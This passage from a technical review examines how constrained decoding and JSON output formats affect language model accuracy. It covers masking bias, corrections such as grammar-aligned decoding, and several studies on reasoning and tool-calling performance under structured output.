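This proof depends largely on its definition of a correct answer as a single string that must be both right and valid under the schema. In the example, a correct object inside a code block counts as a failure, although Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that many programs would accept it.

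The difference can be large when a right answer can be written in several ways. Suppose the answer is one half and the schema allows only a JSON number, so "0.5" is valid and "1/2" is not. The model writes "1" first with probability 0.8 and "0" first with probability 0.2. After "1", it writes "/2" with probability 0.95 and stops with probability 0.05. After "0", it always writes ".5".

| Output | No mask | Token-by-token mask |
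|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 76% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 80% |

If either form counts as correct, the mask lowered accuracy from 96% to 20%. Under the proof's definition, only "0.5" was ever correct, and its probability stayed at 20%. The theorem is true either way, but it covers a narrower question than the one most developers have in mind.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows a milder version of this. Four Qwen models had to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but a mask blocked those words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the substitutes counted as correct. The prompt still asked for the blocked words, so the mask conflicted with the instructions.

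The proof also doesn't cover masks on the reasoning itself, because it holds the reasoning fixed. When a model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask applies from the first brace and can change the reasoning, for example by blocking a line break, a quotation mark or an inequality sign. Nguyen and colleagues treat this case separately and conclude that the mask could help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning it removes. So their theorem does not contradict the losses measured by Lee and colleagues and by Verma.

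### Correcting the mask's bias

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting the bias of token-by-token masking by preserving the relative probabilities that the model gave to complete valid outputs. To do this, the program multiplies the probability of each next token by the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued without constraints after that token. The paper calls this chance the expected future grammaticality.

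In the example of one half, the correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model then finishes validly. After "1" that chance is only 5%, so the weight of "1" is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. After "0" the model always finishes validly, so the weight of "0" is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights become 17% and 83%, so the model answers "0.5" 83% of the time, compared with 20% under the ordinary mask. An ordinary mask in effect sets the chance of finishing validly to one for every token that could lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to produce that output.

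Park and colleagues demonstrate the bias with a real model. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral 8x7B produced one about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. With the grammar, the string ended in 1 only 30% of the time, because every output that began with 0 had to become 00000.

Calculating the exact chance of a valid ending would mean considering every possible continuation, which is impractical for a real model, so Park and colleagues estimate it from repeated samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, begins as an ordinary mask. After each output, it adds up the probability that the mask removed along the path and lowers its estimates for that path. In the one-half example, a single output of "1" would show that 95% of the probability after that token led to invalid text, and the next sample would use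 the corrected weights. The estimates eventually converge on the true values, but for some test problems they were still far off after 2,000 samples.

Matching the model's own preferences did not reliably produce better answers. Park and colleagues had Mistral 7B write short programs that had to fit a grammar. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, while ordinary masking did so in 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems. Such a correction helps when the model already favors the right answer and the mask steers it away, but a biased mask can also happen to steer the model toward the right answer.

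Speed is the other obstacle. Verma found that an ordinary JSON mask slowed generation by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp becomes very slow when there are many invalid outputs, because it has to discover them one at a time. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues avoid this repeated work by training a small model in advance. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 free outputs from the language model and record which ones are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the next token and the parser's current position in the grammar, and its predictions adjust the mask. On average, this brought the distribution of outputs four to five times closer to the target than plain masking did. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The comparison measured how closely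 the outputs matched the model's preferences, and the Mistral results show that a closer match doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

For ordinary JSON and similar formats, Lee and colleagues argue that such corrections can recover little, because the mask causes only a small part of the loss. That seems right for the average open model they tested, but it would not apply to a case like GPT-5.4 nano's XML, where the mask caused almost all of the loss. They also limit their conclusion to formats that affect only presentation. In a program or a formula, the grammar determines what the model can express, and the bias may matter more.

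### Three kinds of constraint under matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested their theory on ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and used an eleventh only to extract answers. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a longer, eight-name version of Last Letter, and problems from the 2026 AIME competition. They kept the prompt the same and added one kind of constraint at a time.

A format constraint enforced the JSON layout but allowed any text as the answer. It made no difference when a model already followed the layout. Qwen3 8B, reasoning inside JSON, scored 75.6% on Last Letter with or without the constraint. Qwen3.5 9B often broke the layout, and the constraint raised its score from 23.1% to 86.7%.

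A validity constraint also restricted the answer, to exactly four letters on Last Letter or to a whole number from 0 to 999 on AIME. This gave the most consistent gains. When Llama 3 8B reasoned in prose and then put its answer in JSON, the format constraint left its Last Letter score at 53.6%, but the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. In one output, the reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but the answer was "oya". With the rule, the model wrote "oyaa". The gain came from information missing from the prompt, which did not say how long the answer should be. Kurt's reply for .txt had used the same kind of rule, so some of the benefit it reported may have come from the four-letter limit and not from JSON.

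A reasoning constraint forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped on GSM8K and AIME, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's AIME score by 6.6 points. The experiment tested no other type of reasoning constraint, so it offers little guidance on more detailed templates.

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap between reasoning in JSON and reasoning in prose comes from the prompt and the required format, and that masking is harmless or better. For models that already follow the format, their figures support this well. For the others, the result depends on the scoring. Qwen3 8B appears in all three studies, with these accuracies in percent:

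| Study | Task | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Answers that do not parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | MATH-500 | 74.9 | 68.4 | Still scored |
| Verma | GSM8K, 200 problems | 95.1 | 93.9 | Chapter does not say |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GSM8K | 56.7 | 90.9 | Counted as wrong |

The 34-point gain in the last row comes almost entirely from more outputs parsing. Without a mask, 62.6% of Qwen3 8B's outputs parsed, and about 91% of those were right (56.7 / 62.6), the same share as with the mask. Likewise, 72% of Llama 3 8B's parsed answers were right without the mask, and 72% of all its answers were right with it. A developer whose software rejects invalid JSON gets the full gain. If the software can find an answer in a code block or after a paragraph of prose, the gain would be much smaller, and there could even be a small loss like the one in the first row.

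Strict scoring can also hide the source of a loss. On the eight-name version of Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored zero without the mask because none of its JSON outputs parsed. With the mask, all its outputs were valid, but only 1.8% were right, compared with 15.5% when the model reasoned in prose before writing its answer in JSON. The unparsed outputs may have contained more right answers than the masked ones. Without a score for the answers in them, it is unclear whether Llama's difficulty came from the request for JSON or from the mask.

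## How the cost depends on a model's spare capacity

Some models lose no correct answers when they have to write in a set format, and others lose almost half. In June 2026, Fan proposed that spare capacity explains the difference. On this view, a model that can solve a problem easily can fill in a schema at the same time, while a model near its limit makes more mistakes when it has to do both.

### Four models on easy and hard problems

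Fan tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fan requested each format in the prompt and did not enforce it with a mask. The free-form prompt contained only an instruction to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt had about 25 kinds of field. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, list every known value with its unit and role, plan the operations and name possible pitfalls. It then had to give a description, an expression, inputs, a result, a unit and a check for each step of the solution, followed by the answer. A long prose prompt covered the same content without JSON.

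The easy problems came from GSM8K. The hard ones, which Fan calls MATH-Hard, were 100 problems from the top difficulty level of a competition mathematics dataset. Scores are percentages, and the MATH-Hard scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | GSM8K, free form | GSM8K, JSON | MATH-Hard, free form | MATH-Hard, long prose | MATH-Hard, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
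| Haiku 4.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.2 | Not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.0 | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

None of the differences on GSM8K was statistically significant. On the hard problems, GPT-4o-mini's score fell about nine points with the longer instructions and another 19 with JSON. An XML version of the schema lowered the score by about as much as JSON did, so the cause is probably not specific to JSON.

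The contrast between easy and hard problems fits Fan's idea, but free-form accuracy is a poor measure of spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same free-form accuracy, but only Haiku lost accuracy under the imposed structure. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o-mini in free form but lost less than half as much accuracy. Fan suggests that solution length is a better measure. On 77 problems that both Claude models solved, Sonnet's median solution was 94 tokens long and Haiku's was 665.

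Fan also tested logic puzzles, tracking of shuffled objects, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model's accuracy on the other hard benchmarks helped predict how much accuracy it would lose on a given one when using JSON (p = 0.004). That result covers 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but only four models. GPT-4o-mini lost between 8 and 26 points on every hard benchmark, so much of the pattern could come from this one model handling long JSON badly. It lost 24 points on shuffled objects even though it had scored 90% in free form.

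The effect also depended on the type of question. JSON lowered Haiku's score on physics questions by 13 points but raised its score on law questions by 15, perhaps because the schema made the model analyze each option in turn.

### Running out of tokens, and a loss that remains

Most of Haiku's loss on MATH-Hard came from the truncation described earlier. Of the 49 JSON answers that hit Fan's original limit, 45 were wrong. The answer is the last field in the schema, so objects that were cut off early didn't include it. Fan's scoring program took the last number in the text instead, which is why the paper reports no extraction failures even though half of the objects were incomplete.

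This also affects Fan's error analysis. Of 35 problems that Haiku solved in free form but not in JSON, Fan classified 20 of the JSON answers as missing part of the reasoning, and concluded that the model had cut its derivations short to fill in fields. But nearly all of Haiku's wrong JSON answers had hit the limit, so many of these derivations may have been missing their last steps for that reason alone.

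None of GPT-4o-mini's answers hit the limit, so it must have lost accuracy in some other way. Its JSON answers were slightly longer than its free-form ones (852 tokens against 752), but much of that length was labels and restatements. With OpenAI's JSON mode and no prescribed fields, the same model scored 51%. This was significantly better than its score with the long schema and not significantly worse than its 60% in free form, so the extra fields evidently did more harm than the JSON syntax.

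Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, field order and types competes with the mathematics for the same limited capacity. That may be right, but the experiment measured only accuracy and length, so its results can't distinguish this explanation from others. The schema also makes the model list its operations before it begins and give a numerical result for each step, which suits arithmetic better than algebra. The long prose prompt includes the same instructions, but a model writing prose can more easily depart from a plan that isn't working.

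### Longer schemas

Fan then varied the schema on the same hard problems. These were separate runs, so the baselines differ slightly from those above. Scores are in percent.

| Required output | Prompt length in characters | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 82 | 86.0 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| Answer only | 73 | 89.7 | 17.0 | 53.7 |
| Reasoning and answer | 117 | 90.3 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
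| Approach, list of steps, answer | 177 | 86.0 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Full schema | 1,774 | 55.3 | 42.3 | 36.3 |

A simple schema with one reasoning field did not measurably lower any of these models' scores. GPT-4o-mini's score fell steadily as the schema grew. Haiku's score collapsed only with the full schema, where truncation was the main problem. GPT-4o scored 17% with the answer-only schema, as one would expect if it obeyed the instruction and wrote no working. Nothing enforced that instruction, so the other models may have written their working anyway.

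Sonnet scored between 91.7% and 95.7% with every schema in the original runs. The later reruns with the full schema scored only 60% and 63%, so Sonnet's apparent ability to handle long schemas without scoring lower is less certain than its results with short ones.

Fan increased the prompt length, the number of fields and the depth of nesting together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. What the fields contain may matter more than how many there are. *Prove What You Can* (2026), on a system for logical inference from ordinary text, used a detailed JSON schema in which every goal, derivation and verdict began with a free-text reasoning field. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The baseline also had a format, with two fields, and the detailed schema broke the problem into parts, which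 may have helped. The result is good evidence that a long schema need not reduce accuracy overall, but any gain from breaking up the problem could hide a small loss from the formatting.

### Why Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in another study

Lee and colleagues found no format tax for Haiku 4.5. Fan initially measured a tax of 36 points for the same model, but the two experiments had little else in common.

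| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Reasoning and answer | About 25 kinds of field |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens, later 8,192 |
| Mathematics problems | All of MATH-500 | 100 from the hardest level |
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Change when the prompt asks for JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points, later −4.7 |

For Haiku, the long schema and the low token limit account for most of the conflict between Fan's results and those of Lee and colleagues, and the harder problems account for little of it. Fan argues that closed models look immune to the format tax because researchers test them on problems that are too easy. But on Fan's own hard problems, Haiku scored 90.3% with a two-field schema (reasoning and answer) and 86.0% in free form, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' result.

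It isn't clear that JSON itself accounts for any of the remaining 4.7 points. With enough room to finish, Haiku scored 84.0% using the full schema, compared with 80.7% using the long prose prompt. The prose run used the lower limit, which may have cut off some answers too, but there is no sign here that JSON reduced the score beyond the loss from the long instructions.

### Opus 4.7 on harder problems

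Fan's evidence that stronger models also lose accuracy comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 96.2% on AIME problems in free form and 91.0% in JSON. Its errors rose from five to twelve, which would matter a great deal if the result were reliable. But an approximate 95% interval for the loss runs from about zero to ten percentage points, and each condition was run only once.

Opus also scored lower in JSON on a second benchmark. Of 198 GPQA questions, it solved 17 only in free form and nine only in JSON, a net loss of four points (p = 0.17). Combining the two benchmarks gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan ran this analysis after seeing the separate results and labels it exploratory. It also leaves out 500 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, where the split was 41 to 40. Including them makes the combined result non-significant (p = 0.17).

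Fan leaves them out on the grounds that Opus solved only 28.8% of them, and a format can't do much harm to a model that is failing anyway. Yet that is still about 144 problems solved in free form, enough for a loss of four or five points to show up. The capacity theory predicts small effects on easy problems, large ones at the edge of a model's ability and small ones again beyond it, which makes it hard to refute without a benchmark at the edge. Fan acknowledges that no public mathematics benchmark puts Opus 4.7 between 50% and 70%, where the theory predicts the largest losses. For now, the AIME result is a good reason to run a larger test and weak evidence that Opus loses accuracy. (With thinking switched on, its JSON score rose to 94.7%.)

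### Models of 3 billion parameters or fewer

If spare capacity matters, the smallest models should lose the most capability. Ray tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion. Each answered 1,000 generated problems in simple arithmetic, last letters, object tracking, true-or-false logic and choosing tool arguments. Ray compared asking for JSON in the prompt with using a mask to enforce a schema that contained only the answer.

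The mask raised schema validity from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Software that reads only valid JSON would have noticed a much smaller change, because many of the correct answers in the unmasked outputs were in text that it couldn't use:

| Outcome | JSON requested | Answer-only schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
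| Invalid | 38.5% | About 0% |

The mask barely changed the number of usable right answers, but it replaced nearly all the invalid outputs with valid wrong ones. A program can detect invalid JSON and try again, but it gets no such warning when a valid object contains a wrong answer, so Ray recommends reporting the rate of valid wrong answers separately.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table includes a further test of Qwen2.5 3B. Some of the scores for requested JSON are calculated from the losses and averages that Ray reports.

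| Model | JSON requested (%) | Schema enforced (%) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.6 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.7 | 11.7 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.0 | 23.7 | 39% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 12.9 | 18.7 | None; it gained |

The smaller the Qwen model, the larger the share of correct answers it lost. SmolLM2 gained from the mask because it was so bad at producing JSON without one. Only about 3% of its unmasked outputs were both valid and right, compared with 18.7% under the mask. Its score also changed when Ray switched serving software, but the scores of the two smaller Qwen models did not.

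Much of the loss probably occurs because the answer-only schema leaves models no room to work through a problem. With the mask, arithmetic accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, the largest drop of any task. Without it, only 3.3% of outputs were both valid and correct, so most correct answers came in outputs that did not fit the schema, where the models could have worked through the problem first. In a smaller test of four models, Ray added a rationale field, and the masked score rose from 26.8% to 36.5%, above the 31.5% for JSON requested in the prompt.

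Outside this group of models, size does not reliably predict the cost. Verma's two models with 8 billion parameters lost 1.2 and 25.3 points under the same mask. On Last Letter, Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside JSON with free reasoning from which a larger model extracted the answer. They enforced a four-letter answer in both cases. As the capacity theory would predict, Qwen3 scored about 21 points lower in JSON at 1.7 billion parameters, 19 lower at 4 billion, and 6 higher at 8 billion. The newer Qwen3.5 showed the reverse, with no difference at 2 billion parameters and losses of 15 points at 4 billion and 13 at 9 billion. The JSON scores of those two larger models had standard deviations of about 28 points across prompts and random seeds, so prompt wording may have mattered more than model size.

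### The calendar test

Ray's most striking result comes from a task that needs almost no reasoning. Qwen2.5 1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Each stated the length, attendee, topic, date and start time, which the model had to copy into a call to a calendar function. A checker compared the call's arguments with the request, ignoring the title. Ray calls the pass rate "executable accuracy".

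| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 100% |
| Executable accuracy | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

All 104 failures under the mask included a wrong duration. The schema required only that the duration be a whole number of at least one, so the object that listed Leo's half-hour meeting as 180 minutes was valid. A stricter schema could have ruled out some implausible lengths, but no general schema could encode this user's request for 30 minutes.

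Masking alone can't easily explain the size of the drop. A mask has nothing to block when every output is already valid, so the two conditions should give the same answers, and something else must have differed. The prompt that Ray prints doesn't list the required fields, yet the model named all of them correctly in 200 unmasked outputs, so it presumably had further instructions. If the masked runs lacked those instructions, the comparison changed the prompt as well as the decoding. The mask may also have fixed the spacing or the order of the fields, which the validity check would ignore. For example, the request gave the duration first, while the schema listed it after the date and start time.

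Verma tested schema enforcement on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, so the mask that enforces the schema had nothing to block and, as one would expect, did not change their accuracy. Qwen3 8B produced valid calls 84.5% of the time. The mask raised that to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. With the mask, every call was valid JSON, but all three models still got more than 40% of the calls wrong.

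Ray's 43.5-point loss is therefore better evidence about one interface than about masks in general. It does show that a validity score can be badly misleading, since both versions of the calendar assistant scored 100% on validity and one got more than half of the meetings wrong.

### Valid structure and correct content

In September 2026, Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested whether a mask could make up for a model's small size. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters completed 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or writing function calls. Chavan scored the structure and the content separately, with and without two masking programs. These are the results for one of them, XGrammar:

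| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the mask, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters easily beat the unmasked model with 3 billion. The larger model gained just as much from its own mask, so it led by 0.005 when both were masked, but a gap that small is meaningless with 14 tasks.

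Most of the improvement comes from correcting the format of answers whose content was already right. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or with a dollar sign, and scored zero. The mask forced them to write numbers, and they scored full marks. Without the mask, every content score is at or just below the share of valid outputs, which suggests that invalid outputs usually scored little or nothing. Dividing each score by that share gives 0.98 for Llama 1B and 0.94 for Qwen3 0.6B, almost the same as their scores with the mask, so the models seem to have handled the content of the tasks equally well with and without it.

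The mask didn't prevent other errors. One task required a web search call and an email call. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without a mask, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. A schema requiring two calls would have rejected that answer, but it couldn't have ensured that the second call was useful. Under XGrammar, Llama 1B wrote both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because Chavan checked that the required arguments were present, not whether they made sense.

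These models are about as small as Ray's, but the mask helped them. The tasks probably explain the difference, since most of Chavan's involve copying or inventing values, which takes little reasoning. But the calendar task is also mostly copying, which is another reason to suspect that something other than the mask went wrong there.

### Models released since mid-2026

Published tests of the format tax don't yet appear to cover models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence is *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which studied wrong answers in well-formed replies. Its experiment had no free-form baseline and enforced no schema, so it can't measure the format tax.

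One study gave 12 models engineering problems, including some with impossible designs, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. Each model had to return four quantities and a single status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". For an impossible beam, three of the quantities still had valid answers and the fourth did not. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 20 impossible beams. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one, although it solved all 20 possible beams and could calculate the collapse load precisely when asked for it separately.

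With a single status for four answers, a model can't decline to give one quantity without withholding the other three. Yang and Wang therefore tried giving each quantity its own status. In a new run on the same beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 impossible designs with the original status, 10 with clearer instructions about when to decline, and 14 with separate statuses. Separate statuses had almost no advantage over the clearer instructions on 40 new impossible designs, where Opus 5 accepted 21 with one status and 20 with separate ones.

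When they asked only whether each new design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40, so it could evidently recognize the problem. In 10 of the 21 replies where it gave a single status and wrongly accepted the design, it even wrote that the load or speed was over the limit. A person reading the whole reply would have seen the contradiction, but software reading only the status field would have recorded the design as solved.

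## Tool calls written as JSON, prose or code

Software that receives a tool call reads only certain fields and acts on them at once. When a model answers a mathematics question in JSON, the format controls how it writes the answer, but when an agent chooses a tool, the format can also limit which choices it has.

### How text becomes an action

To give a model tools, a developer sends the server a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The server adds this list to the text the model reads. The model calls a function by generating text, just as it does for any other output. It writes a marker that opens the call, followed by the function's name and arguments, usually in JSON. A parser finds the marker and extracts the call, then the developer's software runs the function and sends back the result.

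The tool choice setting determines how freely the model can write. vLLM's *Tool Calling* documents the main options for a program that runs open models. Unless the developer has asked for strict arguments, the automatic setting lets the model write without a mask, and the parser looks for calls afterwards. If the developer requires a call, a mask keeps the arguments within the schema, but the model can no longer reply without using a tool. Anthropic forces a call by starting Claude's reply for it. According to Anthropic's *define tools*, Claude then writes no explanation before the call, even if the prompt asks for one.

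Losing that explanation can lower scores sharply. In Fan's test, forcing a function call cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 60% to 10%. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini scored 57%, but it mostly answered in text and used the function on only 8 of 100 problems. GPT-4o wrote text and called the function in the same reply on 70 problems. It scored 57%, compared with 56% in free form, which suggests that the call itself did little harm once the model could write out its working.

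### A schema that rules out every call

A schema for an agent's final report can also prevent the agent from using tools at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a business agent that had to look up information and then report it in JSON. With the JSON schema turned on, the agent stopped looking anything up.

They reproduced the failure on six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters. Every model called a tool in every run when it had tools and no schema, but none did when the schema was also turned on. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini called tools in every run under both conditions. Each model had only five runs per condition, but the cause Li and colleagues found explains why the result was all or nothing.

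They traced it through SGLang, another program that runs open models. SGLang turned the schema into a mask and applied it from the start of the reply. A JSON object must begin with a brace, but the marker that opens a tool call in Qwen models begins with "<", so the mask blocked the marker however likely the model was to write it. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than 20. Requiring a tool call through the server's settings didn't help, and neither did training on up to 6,000 examples, because the mask acts after the model has computed its probabilities. OpenAI's server presumably applies the schema only to the final message.

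The replies were usually valid JSON. Some contained empty lists, and one gave "Simulated Web Search Results" as a buyer's background. Others set "need_search" to true, although no search followed. Li and colleagues suggest that models may also prioritize the schema over taking action. That is possible, but the mask alone explains the missing calls, and a test in which the model cannot make a call is weak evidence of whether it would otherwise have made one.

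They fixed this by letting the agent use its tools without a schema, then applying the schema in a second request that wrote the report. Tool use returned to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and every report was valid. They counted a run as successful if it called a tool and produced valid JSON, so the result doesn't establish that the reports were accurate. *FlowMind* (2026) also found that enforcing JSON severely damaged function calling in smaller models. Its software recovered valid calls when the models could mix them with ordinary text.

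### Recognizing when no tool fits

An agent also has to know when not to call a tool, or it might respond to a legal question by looking up the weather. *The Format Tax* found that a mask lowered performance by only 1.6 points on average, but warned against applying its results to function calling. The difference matters because, as Lee (2026) explains in *Repair, Not Improvement*, a list of permitted tool names determines which answers are possible, and the answer most at risk of being ruled out is the one that names no tool.

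Lee took 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark of tool choice, and paired each with two lists of ten tools. Only one list contained a suitable tool, so the correct answer for the other was "None". Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters answered the requests in English and in Korean translation.

The prompt was identical in all three conditions. In free generation, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the short condition, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the masked condition, the model also had one line, and a mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None". A comparison of free and masked answers alone would have combined the effect of stopping early with the effect of the mask. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

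| Model and language | "None" cases: stopping early | "None" cases: adding the mask | "None" cases: both | Cases with a suitable tool: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
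| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so an experiment without the short condition would have shown almost no effect. In English, the same model lost 29.5 points, mostly because of the mask, even though "None" was always one of the permitted answers.

Lee found that the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct "None" in 698 cases. In 545 of these, the unmasked output had contained no readable answer. In none of the 698 had the model already declined correctly but been marked wrong because of the scoring rule. Lee concludes that the mask made output readable without improving the model's judgment, and the counts support this for most of the cases. In the remaining 153, the model had presumably named a tool, so the mask did reverse some wrong decisions. But it also reversed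 many correct ones, as the losses in English show.

The mask and the short limit together also made the models more likely to name a tool than under free generation. The models chose the right tool more often in all six cases but declined correctly less often in five. Average accuracy over both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, largely because of the 4B model. The 0.6B model in English and the 1.7B model in both languages got worse overall. Most of the 4B model's gain in choosing tools came from stopping early, probably because its longer answers mentioned several tools, which Lee scored as wrong.

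The experiment covers three small models from one family, so its figures may not apply to larger agents. Lee also acknowledges that, across models and languages, the number of errors to fix predicts the mask's benefit just as well as the number of unreadable outputs does.

Verma found that models that are about equally good at making calls can differ greatly in recognizing when not to make one. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B made the correct call 55.5% and 54.5% of the time. When no function applied, Llama correctly made no call in 79.0% of cases, Mistral in 46.0% and Qwen3 8B in 91.5%. Verma excluded a fourth model, which scored 97.5%, because the parser couldn't read its format and had counted its calls as refusals to call.

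### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) set out to provide the standard test of function calling that the field had lacked. The version of the scorer that Verma used compares the function name and arguments in each call with the expected ones, without running the functions. It can therefore catch a well-formed call to the wrong function.

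In that test, a mask made all of Qwen3 8B's calls valid but made few more of them correct. Verma thinks the mask mainly fixed calls that were right in substance but malformed. This would match Lee's finding, though Verma doesn't show how individual answers changed.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) gives clearer examples of what a schema misses. Four open models took 300 restaurant orders, first with the schema only described in the prompt and then with it also enforced. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced valid objects every time in both conditions, but only 83.0% of its orders were right with the prompt alone and 81.3% with enforcement. Qwen3 30B was also always valid and was right about 31% of the time. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, it ordered avocado in both. It also accepted an order for cheese sauce on fries from a customer who wanted no dairy.

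The scoring counted even a missing default size as an error, so the low overall scores overstate how many orders would have caused problems. A separate measure tracked the rate of orders that the agent should not have accepted, such as ones that conflicted with an allergy. Enforcing the schema lowered this rate from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, a statistically significant drop, and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma 2 2B. Even with enforcement, a developer would need software to check each order against the menu and the customer's restrictions.

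### Choosing tools in prose

If JSON makes tool calls harder, a model might do better by answering in words. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, October 2025) tested this idea with a separate model call that only selects tools. In that call, the model lists every available tool and marks each one YES or NO. A simple parser reads the list, the software runs the chosen tools, and another model can then write the reply to the user.

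Suppose a customer of a music venue asks about student prices and wants a receipt for an old order. With three tools available, the two formats might look like this:

```
Thinking: The customer wants a discount and an old receipt.
Available discounts - YES
Past purchases - YES
Talk to a human - NO
Assessment finished.
```

```
{"name": "check_available_discounts", "arguments": {}}
{"name": "check_past_purchases", "arguments": {}}
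```

Johnson and colleagues compared the formats on ten models. They wrote 16 messages for a venue's customer service agent with seven tools and 16 for a mental health agent with eight. They ran each message five times with each of two versions of the prompt, for a total of 6,400 trials across all models and formats. An answer was correct only if it selected exactly the right set of tools. None of the tools took arguments.

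Average accuracy was 69.1% when models wrote tool calls as JSON and 87.5% when they wrote them as prose. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points from the switch to prose, and closed models gained 10.6. GPT-5 rose from 85.9% to 92.2%, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 90%.

Johnson and colleagues credit part of the gain to separating tool selection from the reply, but their printed prompts suggest that the model only had to select tools in the JSON version too. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the benefit of a separate step. The JSON prompt also told the model to write its thoughts first, so a lack of reasoning before the call can't easily explain the gain either.

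Several other things changed along with the format. The prose version required the model to decide on every tool, while the JSON version required it to name only the ones it wanted. This could matter for the 14 of 32 messages that needed several tools, and Johnson and colleagues report that such messages failed more often with JSON. The prose prompt in the mental health scenario also set a lower threshold, asking for topics that had come up or were relevant, while the JSON prompt asked only for topics that were "clearly mentioned". One tool description, identical in both versions, told the model to "say YES" to another tool, which makes sense only for the prose list.

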